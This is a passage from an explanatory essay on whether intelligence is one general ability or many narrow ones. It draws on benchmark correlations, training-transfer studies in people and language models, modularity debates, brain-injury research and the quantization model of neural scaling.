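The benchmarks themselves can also change the correlations. When most models get nearly full marks, the differences between their scores shrink, and noise makes up more of the remaining variation. In the four-year example, a ceiling that reduced the variance due to progress from 4 to 1 and left the noise unchanged would lower the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the models' abilities stayed the same.

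Benchmarks in this state are called saturated. Zhu cites a study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, with older ones saturated more often than newer ones. Saturation may have affected the last period in Krakauer's table, because the best scores on the exam questions were levelling off at about 94%.

Over a long period, floors and ceilings can raise the correlations between benchmarks. If the old models fail almost everything and the new ones pass almost everything, the scores form two clusters and any two benchmarks will correlate highly. That correlation gives very little evidence about whether the new model that is best at law is also the best at coding.

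The choice of benchmarks matters too, because including several near-copies of one test strengthens whatever component they share. Navasardyan and Davtyan found two pairs of close substitutes among their twelve benchmarks. When they merged each pair into one, 22 of the 51 models moved by at least three places in the overall ranking. GPT-4o rose nine places, because it was relatively weak at pointing and the original list included two pointing benchmarks.

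Burnham suggests a test that would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that no model had seen its questions, and check whether its scores followed the general component. If they did, it would be hard to argue that developers had trained that ability separately. But it is difficult for outsiders to judge what is unusual for a model, because they do not know what it saw in training. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them. The best-known unusual benchmarks may therefore make models look less general than they are.

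## Does learning one task improve performance on others?

Researchers can find out whether one ability helps another by running an experiment that changes one thing at a time, but not from correlations between scores. If they train a model further on mathematics alone and it then writes better code, the mathematics training caused the improvement, unless the difference is due to chance.

Experiments with people are harder because nobody can keep an untrained copy of a person for comparison. People also tend to do better the second time they take a test, whatever they did in between. Researchers therefore give the same tests to a control group. A passive control group waits between the two tests, while an active one practises something else, so that its members have as much contact with the researchers and as much reason to expect improvement as the trained group.

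If practice on one task doesn't improve performance on others, that supports the separate-learning version of the claim. It is weaker evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms, because two tasks may share a mechanism even if practising one doesn't help with the other, as with memorising capitals and memorising kings.

### Identical elements

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported experiments in which people practised tasks such as estimating the areas of paper rectangles. Their estimates improved, but the improvement carried over only partly to shapes of a different size or form. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only if the two have "identical elements". Many teachers at the time believed instead that Latin and geometry trained the mind as a whole.

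This idea is close to Thomson's later one that tests correlate because they share elements. It explains why learning to carry in addition helps with long multiplication, which also uses carrying. It is less helpful when nobody can list a task's elements beforehand. A supporter could say that chess and geometry share an element if practice at chess improved geometry, and that they share none if it didn't. To test the idea, researchers have to name the shared element before training it.

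### Training working memory

Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is a good candidate for an element that many tasks share. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites correlations between working memory and intelligence from 0.48 to 0.85, depending on the method of analysis. If a larger working memory causes better reasoning, training that enlarges it should improve reasoning.

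The usual exercise is the dual n-back. A square moves around a grid while a voice reads out letters, and the player has to notice whenever the position or the letter matches the one n steps earlier. The program raises n as the player improves. In an early study that Hagemann and colleagues describe, people did this for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. They improved more than a passive control group on abstract reasoning puzzles, and those who trained longer gained more.

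Later experiments with active control groups did not show the same benefit. In one, people improved by 44% on the exercise after 20 days but gained no more than the control groups on the reasoning puzzles. In another, after 20 training sessions, people did slightly worse than before on six of eight reasoning tests.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working memory training does not improve performance on measures of intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Hagemann and colleagues give approximate effect sizes from an analysis of 87 studies that appears to be the same one. Compared with active control groups, training improved performance by about 0.8 standard deviations (which would be 12 points on an IQ scale) on the trained tasks and close copies of them, and by about 0.3 (4.5 points) on other tests of working memory. The average gain was below 0.1 (less than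 1.5 points) on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

Melby-Lervåg and colleagues found no relationship between the size of a study's gains in working memory and the size of its gains in reasoning and reading. This is evidence against the explanation that the training just didn't enlarge working memory enough. Some researchers still argue that n-back training slightly improves reasoning, and dispute that the apparent benefit is due to the choice of control group.

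In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a randomised trial of adults aged 18 to 40, people who trained their working memory online for six weeks scored higher on several intelligence tests afterwards. So did the control groups, who had either practised quick responses or done no training, which shows why such groups matter. The working memory group gained no more than the others, even on working memory tests that differed from the training. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similar conclusion about programs that promise to improve athletes' performance by training their general perception or thinking.

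Hagemann and colleagues also tested the effect of interfering with working memory, by giving 60 people reasoning puzzles while a second task occupied part of it. People did worse at the puzzles when the second task occupied the part that directs attention. This interference accounted for 15% of the variance in puzzle scores and 40% of the variance in scores on tests of working memory itself. So reasoning seems to use working memory, although practising one doesn't noticeably improve the other.

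### A year of school

Most of these training programs are short. Two of those that Hagemann and colleagues describe came to only 10 or 12 hours in total, and a year of school is far longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people. Researchers can't randomly send some children home, so these studies used three substitutes for an experiment:

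| What the studies compare | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| Children on either side of the birthday cut-off for starting school, allowing for age | 5.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a law that lengthened compulsory schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| People with the same earlier test score but different amounts of education | 1.2 IQ points |

The largest figure comes from children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that checked whether this gain lasted into adulthood. The changes in schooling laws are probably the best evidence that the effect lasts. One Norwegian reform added two years of school at different times in different places, and it raised young men's later scores by about 3.7 points for each extra year of school. Across studies of such laws, the benefit was no smaller among people tested at about 70 than among those tested at 18. However,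 the laws mainly affected people who would otherwise have left school as early as possible, and others might gain less.

The smallest figure is the least certain. Tests measure ability imperfectly, so if two people had the same score on an earlier test, the one who went on to university was probably a little more able to begin with. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection to estimates for higher education and finds a smaller effect after correcting for measurement error.

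School also improved scores on tests of things it doesn't directly teach. In the cut-off studies, an extra year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests, including reasoning. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that schooling may teach better strategies and test-taking skills, or may place more demands on memory and reasoning than life outside school.

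But a year of school includes hundreds of different lessons, so if scores rise on ten tests, children may have learned one thing that helps with all ten, or many things that help with one or two each. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not tell which, because few of the studies had measured a general factor.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied this question in 1,091 people from the Edinburgh area. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and at about 70 they took ten tests of reasoning, memory and speed. Scores on all ten tests correlated positively, and parallel analysis indicated one factor, so the group showed the usual general factor, g.

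The researchers then compared three explanations of how education affects scores. If it works only through g, its effect on each test is:

effect of education on g × the test's loading on g

In the first of three models, education affects test scores only through g. The estimated effect on g is 0.15, so a test with a g loading of 0.8 should gain 0.12 and one with a loading of 0.4 should gain 0.06, measured in standard deviations of the score for each standard deviation of education. In the second model, education affects g and also some individual tests directly. In the third, it affects individual tests directly but not g.

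The third explanation fitted best. Education was directly linked to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering short stories. It had no detectable link to the other three, which test working memory by having people repeat digits backwards, rearrange letters and numbers, and copy sequences of taps. Training programs have also had little success improving working memory.

The evidence against an effect on g is not conclusive. All three explanations fitted the data well, with almost the same RMSEA (the measure of misfit used earlier for AI benchmarks), at 0.060 or 0.061. Ritchie and colleagues preferred the third because it did better on a measure of fit that penalises extra complexity. They also had only one test from childhood, and a general benefit could have faded in the nearly sixty years before the next tests. They add that first learning to read or count might raise general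 ability, but they could not test this because all their participants had learned to do so before age 11.

Learning one task may also make others easier to learn. A child who can read can learn history, cookery and law from books, although reading lessons teach none of these. Most training studies would miss this benefit because they measure whether someone immediately does better at another task, not whether they can now learn it faster.

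### Training models on mathematics alone

Researchers can keep a copy of a language model from before it was trained on a task. They usually start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no further training, and train copies of it in different ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

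Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used both methods on copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, with the same mathematics problems. The fine-tuned copy in this table imitated long solutions by a larger model, and all the figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
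| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Health-care exam questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made the model better at everything in the table. Fine-tuning it instead made it almost as good at mathematics but worse than the base model at coding, conversation and following instructions. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 publicly available models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning generally transferred what they learned to other tasks better.

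The same practice problems can help or harm a model's other abilities, depending on how the model learns from them. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, even on questions unrelated to mathematics. Some of the lost performance on other tasks may come from new habits, such as writing a long solution where a short reply would do, rather than from lost knowledge.

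The size of the transfer is hard to state in one number. Huan and colleagues use a "transferability index", the average percentage gain on other tasks divided by the average percentage gain in mathematics. It came to 79.6% for reinforcement learning on the four benchmarks of other reasoning. But nearly nine-tenths of that gain comes from the planning benchmark, where the base model started so low that its score rose sixfold. Another copy, fine-tuned on shorter solutions, had an index of 741.5% because it had improved so little at mathematics. (The paper also prints an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on these four benchmarks, but its own scores average 51.0.)

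### Which subjects help which?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects. The logic problems were about islands where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The puzzles were of 36 other types. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
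|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training the model on logic improved its mathematics 94% as much as training it on mathematics did. Training it on mathematics improved its logic only 12% as much as training it on logic did. For a model like this one, almost any practice seems to improve mathematics, while logic and puzzles seem to require separate training.

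*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division in two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, trained on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science after training on other subjects. They improved very little at logic, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables unless they practised those tasks directly. Even in mathematics and coding, training on other subjects helped mostly with easier problems.

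Models that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics also did badly on logic. Two such models based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.0% and 0.6% on puzzles where the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six subjects, including puzzles of this kind, and it scored 39.4%.

Both groups suggest that the difference comes from the base models' pretraining data. The internet contains a great deal of mathematics and code but presumably fewer puzzles about knights and knaves. On this explanation, reinforcement learning often helps a model use mathematics it has already learned, and almost any practice is enough. Cheng and colleagues cite a study in which a model's mathematics improved even when the rewards were random. Similarly, a student who knows mathematics but has never sat an exam might do better on a mathematics exam after a practice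 exam in history, without learning any mathematics from it.

A comparison with repeated attempts supports this. Cheng and colleagues counted a competition problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. Their smaller trained model was well ahead of its base model when k was small, but the base model caught up at 64 attempts, so it could already solve those problems, though less reliably. However, the larger trained model stayed ahead of its base model throughout, and on the house puzzles, training took both models beyond what their base models could do.

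Some of the apparent transfer may be even shallower. Guessing would score 25% on GPQA's four-option science questions, but Yang and colleagues' model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Mathematics training raised its score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so the model may have learned mainly to finish its answers in the right form. Cheng and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by continuing each run until the scores levelled off and by repeating the experiment with the larger model, which followed instructions better from the start. They found much the same pattern.

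### When practice does harm

Training can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on only harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture, scores on one set of competition problems rose by 5.9 points, but scores on simple programming problems fell by 9.2.

The order of training matters too. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then mathematics, it scored 25% on science questions, compared with 38% after science alone. When they trained it on mathematics first and then science, it scored 41% on science. Training on mathematics, science and logic together produced a score of 95% on logic, compared with 88% after logic alone. Some of the harm therefore comes from training on subjects one after another, and doesn't show that the subjects inevitably compete.

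*Gym-V* (2026) reports similar results for models that work with images. Training on a broad range of visual tasks tended to help with others, while narrow training could hurt. A model trained on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, got worse at 2048, a game about sliding numbered tiles together. The paper attributes such losses to a "default strategy" that works in one game and fails in another. It measures how widely training transfers by adding up the gains on all the other tasks and ignoring the losses, so harmful training can look useful.

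These patterns may not hold for every model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested models on subjects other than the one they were trained on. In nine of twelve pairings of subjects, the trained model had a higher statistically guaranteed minimum accuracy than the base model. Training on mathematics helped the most, but training on other subjects either left mathematics unchanged or made it worse. Training on SQL, a language for searching databases, lowered the mathematics result by 4 points. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that every kind of training greatly improved mathematics. Training on other subjects may help mathematics less, and harm it more, when a model already uses most of the mathematics it knows.

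In these experiments, the same model can get better at mathematics by training on almost anything, but better at logic almost only by training on logic, so the results don't fit neatly into either of Burnham's two worlds.

### Skill and the price of learning it

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like. The lookup table for three-digit sums is an extreme case, because its makers paid for every answer. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Without its weights for different tasks and levels of skill, his formula is roughly:

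intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations go beyond what the system has practised. Priors are the useful knowledge it starts with, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. If two students reach the same level in Spanish, but one needed half as much prior knowledge and experience, the formula gives her twice the score. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, so, as with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Someone also still has to choose the tasks.

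On this definition, a system could have high general intelligence even if none of its skills helped with the others. Someone who can learn any list of kings or capitals in one reading is an efficient learner, though no list helps with the next. The transfer experiments and Chollet's measure therefore test somewhat different things. A simple sum brings them together. If a learner pays a shared cost F once and then m for each new task, n tasks cost:

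F + n × m

Suppose one system needs 100 hours of training for each task and shares nothing between tasks, while another needs 9,000 hours of general training and then 10 hours for each task. Both need 10,000 hours to learn 100 tasks, but to learn 1,000, the first needs 100,000 hours and the second 19,000. The claim that tasks are learned separately is about the training each additional task needs (m). A large amount of general training (F) makes a system slow to train, but it doesn't make its abilities narrow.

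In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng argues that m is still high for language models. He says that a developer who wants a model to be good at a particular programming language or a niche in finance may have to find or generate a lot of data and clean it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. A typical person has read and practised far less but, in Ng's view, can generalise to a much wider range of tasks. He still calls language models more general than earlier systems, because reading the public web gave them some knowledge of many subjects.

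Developers' spending is only indirect evidence of how few examples models need to learn a task. A company may pay for thousands of examples to make a model slightly more reliable than its competitors, even if a hundred would have made it good. People also come to a new task with whatever evolution has built into the brain, and with years of seeing, moving and talking. Chollet's formula includes such priors, but nobody knows how large they are, so we can't yet use it to calculate exactly how much more efficient people are.

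### Tasks that developers did not prepare for

Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that models do not need separate training for every skill. It tests models on puzzles from an undisclosed game, similar to chess puzzles, and their results have improved even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on that game. In MirrorCode, another of its benchmarks, models write a large software package from scratch. They did nearly as well in programming languages with little available training data as in common ones.

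Neither result shows how far this ability extends. A rare programming language usually has the same loops, functions and lists as a common one, so much of the skill carries over, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. Epoch says it is less clear how well models do on tasks further from their training, including tasks whose answers are hard to check.

A model can also do well at a new task without getting better at it with practice. In Epoch's EBR-bench, models play a long, complicated board game repeatedly. They were not bad at it at first, but they showed little or no improvement between games. A person normally gets better at a board game over ten plays, and Chollet's definition is about this kind of learning.

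ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series Chollet began, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In July the foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 30%.

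The foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day in September. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its record of what has happened. The lower score is from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and so gives the fairer comparison. The higher score is from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

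These scores are strong evidence against the view that current models can only repeat skills from training. They don't show how much of the improvement came from more efficient learning. The games in the main test are not public, but developers have known since March what kind of game to expect and could have had their models practise similar ones. The second harness's features may help with any long task, as taking notes helps a person, but if they suit these games particularly well, its designers supplied some of the knowledge that the model was supposed to work out during the test.

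Outsiders usually can't check what a model was trained on, which is also a problem for the transfer experiments. Yang et al. and Cheng et al. explain their results by how much logic and mathematics the base models' training data contained, but they inferred this and did not measure it. If researchers call a subject unfamiliar partly because training on other subjects doesn't improve performance on it, the explanation becomes circular. Epoch's secrecy about its game makes it harder for developers to prepare, but also prevents anyone else from judging how closely the game resembles familiar ones. A better test would be to remove a whole subject from the text used to train a large model, and then count how many examples the model needs to learn it.

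## Are minds built from separate parts or a shared one?

Transfer experiments can miss a part that two tasks share, as they seem to with working memory and reasoning. Researchers therefore also test whether abilities rely on separate mechanisms by studying which abilities a brain injury removes, which brain regions are active during a task, and how a trained neural network computes its answers.

### A box of tools

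The economist Robin Hanson argued for many parts with a parody. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), reprinted in the collection *Our Future*, he imagines someone who discovers a theory of "betterness", uses it to improve their health, jokes and business sense, then improves the theory itself, and soon rules the world. Nobody fears this, because nobody expects one theory to cover all those things. Hanson thinks that people who fear a machine rapidly improving its own intelligence wrongly expect one theory to cover all mental abilities, because by "intelligence" they mean little more than mental betterness. In his view, an intelligent thing has many useful capabilities, and there is generally no quick way to improve them all.

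Hanson allows one exception. If a drug leaves someone barely able to think, many abilities will recover together when it wears off. He treats this as removing an artificial restriction, but the drug is also a single cause affecting many abilities, like the upbringing of Shalizi's imaginary children. The parody doesn't show how common such causes are. It also assumes much of what is in dispute, since good health and good jokes plainly have little in common, but algebra and planning a rail trip may share a great deal.

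In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson drew on the history of innovation. Locomotives improved mostly in small steps, and in every academic field the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. He expected intelligence to be similar, with most of its value in many tools that are not fully general, but said that a single innovation with a big effect on a system's performance could change his mind. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which is much harder to believe now.

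Training networks to predict the next word of web text is a good candidate for such an innovation, because it made them better at mathematics, coding and law together. Hanson could fairly reply that it also needed decades of cheaper hardware and many small improvements. But the history of innovation is only indirect evidence about what a mind contains, since engineers may need many small inventions to build one engine.

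The anthropologist John Tooby went further in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), proposing that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others." He argues that because the universe is vast and brains are tiny, a useful program has to discard nearly all the information it receives and keep only what matters for its own kind of problem. He says evolution solved this by bundling together many "idiot savants" that each make up for some of the others' blind spots.

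It is plausible that no program can be good at everything, as the no-free-lunch theorem also implies. But Tooby's law is too strong as stated, because practice on logic problems made language models better at mathematics, not worse. Tooby also denied that general intelligence would appear once computers had enough transistors. Larger networks trained by a single method have since become better at a very wide range of tasks, which is evidence against his view, though training may still have built idiot savants inside them.

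Cosmides and Tooby are more cautious in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A desert ant can walk straight home after wandering far for food because its nervous system tracks the directions and distances it travels. A male mouse often kills unrelated pups, but mating starts a timer in his brain that makes him stop a few days before his own could be born. As far as anyone knows, neither animal can use these calculations for anything else.

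Cosmides and Tooby think that humans have hundreds of dedicated programs, for tasks such as judging personality and recognising status. Yet they accept that humans can also improvise, and call this a profound puzzle. They suggest that people have an unusually large number of specialised programs, and a system that regulates how information passes between them and tracks when that information applies. So even two of the best-known defenders of separate parts include a system that works across those parts in their account.

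### Four cards

Their main experimental evidence, including the problems about Leos and cookies, comes from versions of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The player has to say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A, which might have an odd number on the back, and 7, which might have a vowel. The 4 can't break the rule, whatever is on its back. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students got this right, and 46% chose A and 4.

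In *The logic of social exchange*, Cosmides (1989) used the same puzzle with rules about benefits that people have to earn. In one version, the men of a tribe regard cassava root as an aphrodisiac, and the rule is that a man who eats it must have a tattoo on his face. Most people correctly checked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. The rule was new to them, so familiarity can't explain their success. She concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for reasoning about social exchange, which detects anyone who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement.

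Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, describe experiments that point to another explanation. They argue that people hardly reason about the cards at all. People understand the rule in its context, as they would understand any remark, and choose the cards that seem relevant. In one experiment, the prince of an imaginary country denies that it has economic problems and claims that everyone of working age has a job. This makes readers think of unemployed people, so they check the person of working age and the person without a job. If he says instead that everyone over 65 is without a job, few readers think of checking for pensioners who work. Neither version involves cheating, but the success rates are very different:

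| Rule | Correct choice of cards |
|---|---|
| If a card has a vowel, it has an even number | 4% |
| If someone has a certain disease, they are forgetful | 26% |
| If you borrow the car, you must fill the tank | 76% |
| If someone is of working age, they have a job | 70% |
| If someone is over 65, they do not have a job | 25% |
| If someone travels to East Africa, they must have a cholera vaccination (rule in force) | 62% |
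| The same rule, no longer in force | 15% |

The employment rules show that people can do about as well when there is no cheating to detect. The vaccination rule is weaker evidence against Cosmides, because nobody can cheat on a rule that is no longer in force. A cheater-detection mechanism would therefore have nothing to detect in the last case either.

Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick replied that a specialised mechanism should override a general one whenever both apply. On this view, people use general comprehension for the employment rule and cheater detection for the car rule. Sperber and Girotto accept that a cheater-detection mechanism may exist, but say experiments with this puzzle have not tested for it. Their own explanation also relies on a specialised mechanism, one that evolved for working out what speakers mean. If they are right, the puzzle provides little evidence for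 cheater detection, but this would not show that people have a single general ability to reason.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the two kinds of problem are not logically the same. In the vowel puzzle, people have to find out whether a rule is true, while in the car puzzle they take the rule for granted and look for people who have broken it. If he is right, the puzzles should count as two tasks, and the difference in success rates is less surprising.

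Two findings support a special mechanism better than the success rates do. *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* reports that people did no worse on social-exchange problems when a second task occupied their attention, but did worse on another version of the puzzle. But understanding an ordinary remark also takes little effort, so Sperber and Girotto might expect the same result. Their theory has more trouble explaining a 2002 case study by Valerie Stone and colleagues, though it covers only one brain-damaged patient. He did much worse on rules about social exchange than on rules about safety precautions, although the two kinds of rule have the same form and healthy people find them about equally hard.

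A special mechanism for social rules might also be learned rather than evolved. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* reports that language models, too, reason better when a problem's content fits what they know of the world. These models did not evolve to detect cheats, so a large difference in performance between two logically similar problems can arise without an evolved module for either. The finding doesn't show how people acquire the ability, though, because the models learned from text written by people who may have such a mechanism.

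### What decides which part to use?

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that perception and language depend on specialised systems that work fast and largely ignore what else a person knows. But in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he rejected the view that the whole mind consists of such systems. A cheater detector, for example, works only on social exchanges. Nothing in the light that reaches the eye marks a situation as a social exchange, so some other mechanism has to recognise it as one before the detector can start. If that mechanism is also specialised, something else has to select its inputs, and so on, until we reach a mechanism that can deal with situations of any kind.

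One reply is that no general mechanism has to sort incoming information, because every specialised part could receive all of it and respond only to the kind it handles. This weakens the argument that such a mechanism must exist. But Fodor also pointed out that evidence for a belief can come from anywhere. Someone deciding whether a friend will be late may consider the weather, the friend's old car and a remark he made last week about his boss. Many specialised parts could each contribute something, but their contributions have to be combined somewhere.

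*Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* proposes dropping the term "modularity" but defends the old reason for expecting the mind to have a lot of structure, which is that words such as "memory" and "attention" are too abstract to explain how anyone finds food or keeps an ally. "General reasoning" has the same problem, because it names something people can do without explaining how they do it.

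Jacob Cannell suggested in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on the website LessWrong, that a general system could build the specialised parts. On his view, a brain begins with powerful learning methods, a rough wiring plan and some simple innate circuits. Different regions then specialise because they learn from different signals.

Experiments on ferrets suggest that what a brain area does depends partly on the input it receives. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Cells there began to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual part of the brain do, and the ferrets could see with them. But the new visual area was less orderly than a normal one, so the original wiring matters too.

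Reading is a clearer example in people. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and most people could not read until recently, so a reading module had no time to evolve. Yet nearly everyone who learns to read develops a patch near the back of the brain, usually on the left, that responds strongly to written words. Damage to this patch can leave a person able to write but not to read.

So a dissociation doesn't show that the damaged part evolved to support the lost ability. Adult minds could contain many specialised parts even if the separate-learning version were false, as with the imaginary company's three copies of one network.

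### What injuries and scans show

Brain scans show that many different hard tasks activate some of the same regions. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls these frontal and parietal regions the multiple-demand network. In 2013, Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading information. Parts of the network were more active during the harder versions of all or nearly all the tasks.

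These results don't prove that the tasks use the same machinery. Each point in such a scan combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and two tasks could use different neurons that lie side by side. A region may also become active during a task without being necessary for it.

Brain damage provides better evidence that the multiple-demand network matters. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with damage to limited areas of the brain. Those with more damage to the network had lost more of their ability to solve new problems, as measured by tests that correlate strongly with g. Damage elsewhere did not predict this loss. If the ability were spread evenly over the brain, as it would be if Thomson's elements were scattered at random, only the total amount of damage should matter.

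The language system is different. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that people do not need language for most kinds of thought. Some patients who have lost nearly all their language can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what causes what. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could not use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a simple sentence. They could still do subtraction, where the order of the numbers also matters, and solve problems with brackets.

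In 2018, Woolgar, Duncan, Fedorenko and others compared the two systems in people with brain injuries, using scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each system was damaged. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted poorer problem-solving but not poorer verbal fluency, which is how many words in a given category someone can produce in a short time. Damage to the language system predicted poorer verbal fluency but not poorer problem-solving. Each kind of damage predicted a different deficit, so a difference in difficulty between the tests can't explain the results.

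This is strong evidence that no single part does all of our thinking. But it also counts against the separate-mechanism version, because many tasks appear to share an important part, the multiple-demand network. A student probably uses this network for algebra and for planning a rail trip, and uses it together with the language system when she writes an essay.

The network has several regions that may do different things, so it is not necessarily a single ability. Different tasks may use different combinations of these regions, as process overlap theory predicts. The injury studies also do not show that the network causes the differences between healthy people's scores, since it may work about equally well in all healthy people.

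### Learning one skill at a time

Neural networks are easier to examine than brains, and one theory of how they improve comes close to the claim that intelligence is very many narrow abilities. As language models get larger, their average loss, which measures how badly they predict the next piece of text, falls smoothly, but some individual abilities seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain both facts by supposing that a network learns separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that each quantum is either learned or not at any moment.

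The theory has three assumptions. Prediction depends on a long list of quanta, networks learn the most frequently used ones first, and the frequency of use falls in a regular way down the list. If k is a quantum's place on the list, the share of predictions that need it is proportional to:

k^−(α+1)

The number α is positive and sets how fast use falls. In the simplest version, each prediction needs one quantum, and lacking that quantum always adds the same amount to the loss. A network that has learned the first n quanta then makes extra errors only on predictions that need a later one. To find how many there are, we add up the frequencies of all the later quanta, which gives approximately:

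∫ₙ^∞ k^−(α+1) dk = n^−α / α

The excess loss, the loss above the lowest any network could reach, is therefore proportional to n^−α. If α is 1, the first quantum is needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. A network with the first 10 quanta lacks the quanta needed for 5.8% of predictions. With 100 quanta this falls to 0.6%, and with 1,000 to 0.06%. Each new quantum lowers the loss in a single step, but the later steps are so small that the curve looks smooth.

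Two more assumptions connect this to network size and the amount of data. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its parameter count, N, and its excess loss falls as N^−α. If a network learns a quantum only after training on a certain number of examples that use it, rare quanta take much more data to learn, and excess loss falls more slowly, as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the number of training examples. When α is 1, learning ten times as many quanta takes a hundred times as much data.

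Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd or even number of ones. Another part of the input identified the subtask. The researchers made some subtasks much more common than others, with α at 0.4. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, starting with the common ones, while their average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built separate subtasks into the problem.

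They then examined the Pythia language models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Among the six smallest, average loss fell with size at a rate that gives an α of about 0.083. If the simple version of the theory held for these models, the list of quanta would be extremely long, which would fit very well with the view that intelligence consists of a huge number of narrow abilities. By our calculation, the most common quantum would serve about 8% of predictions, the thousand most common together about 46%, and the million most common about 70%. A network would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its excess loss.

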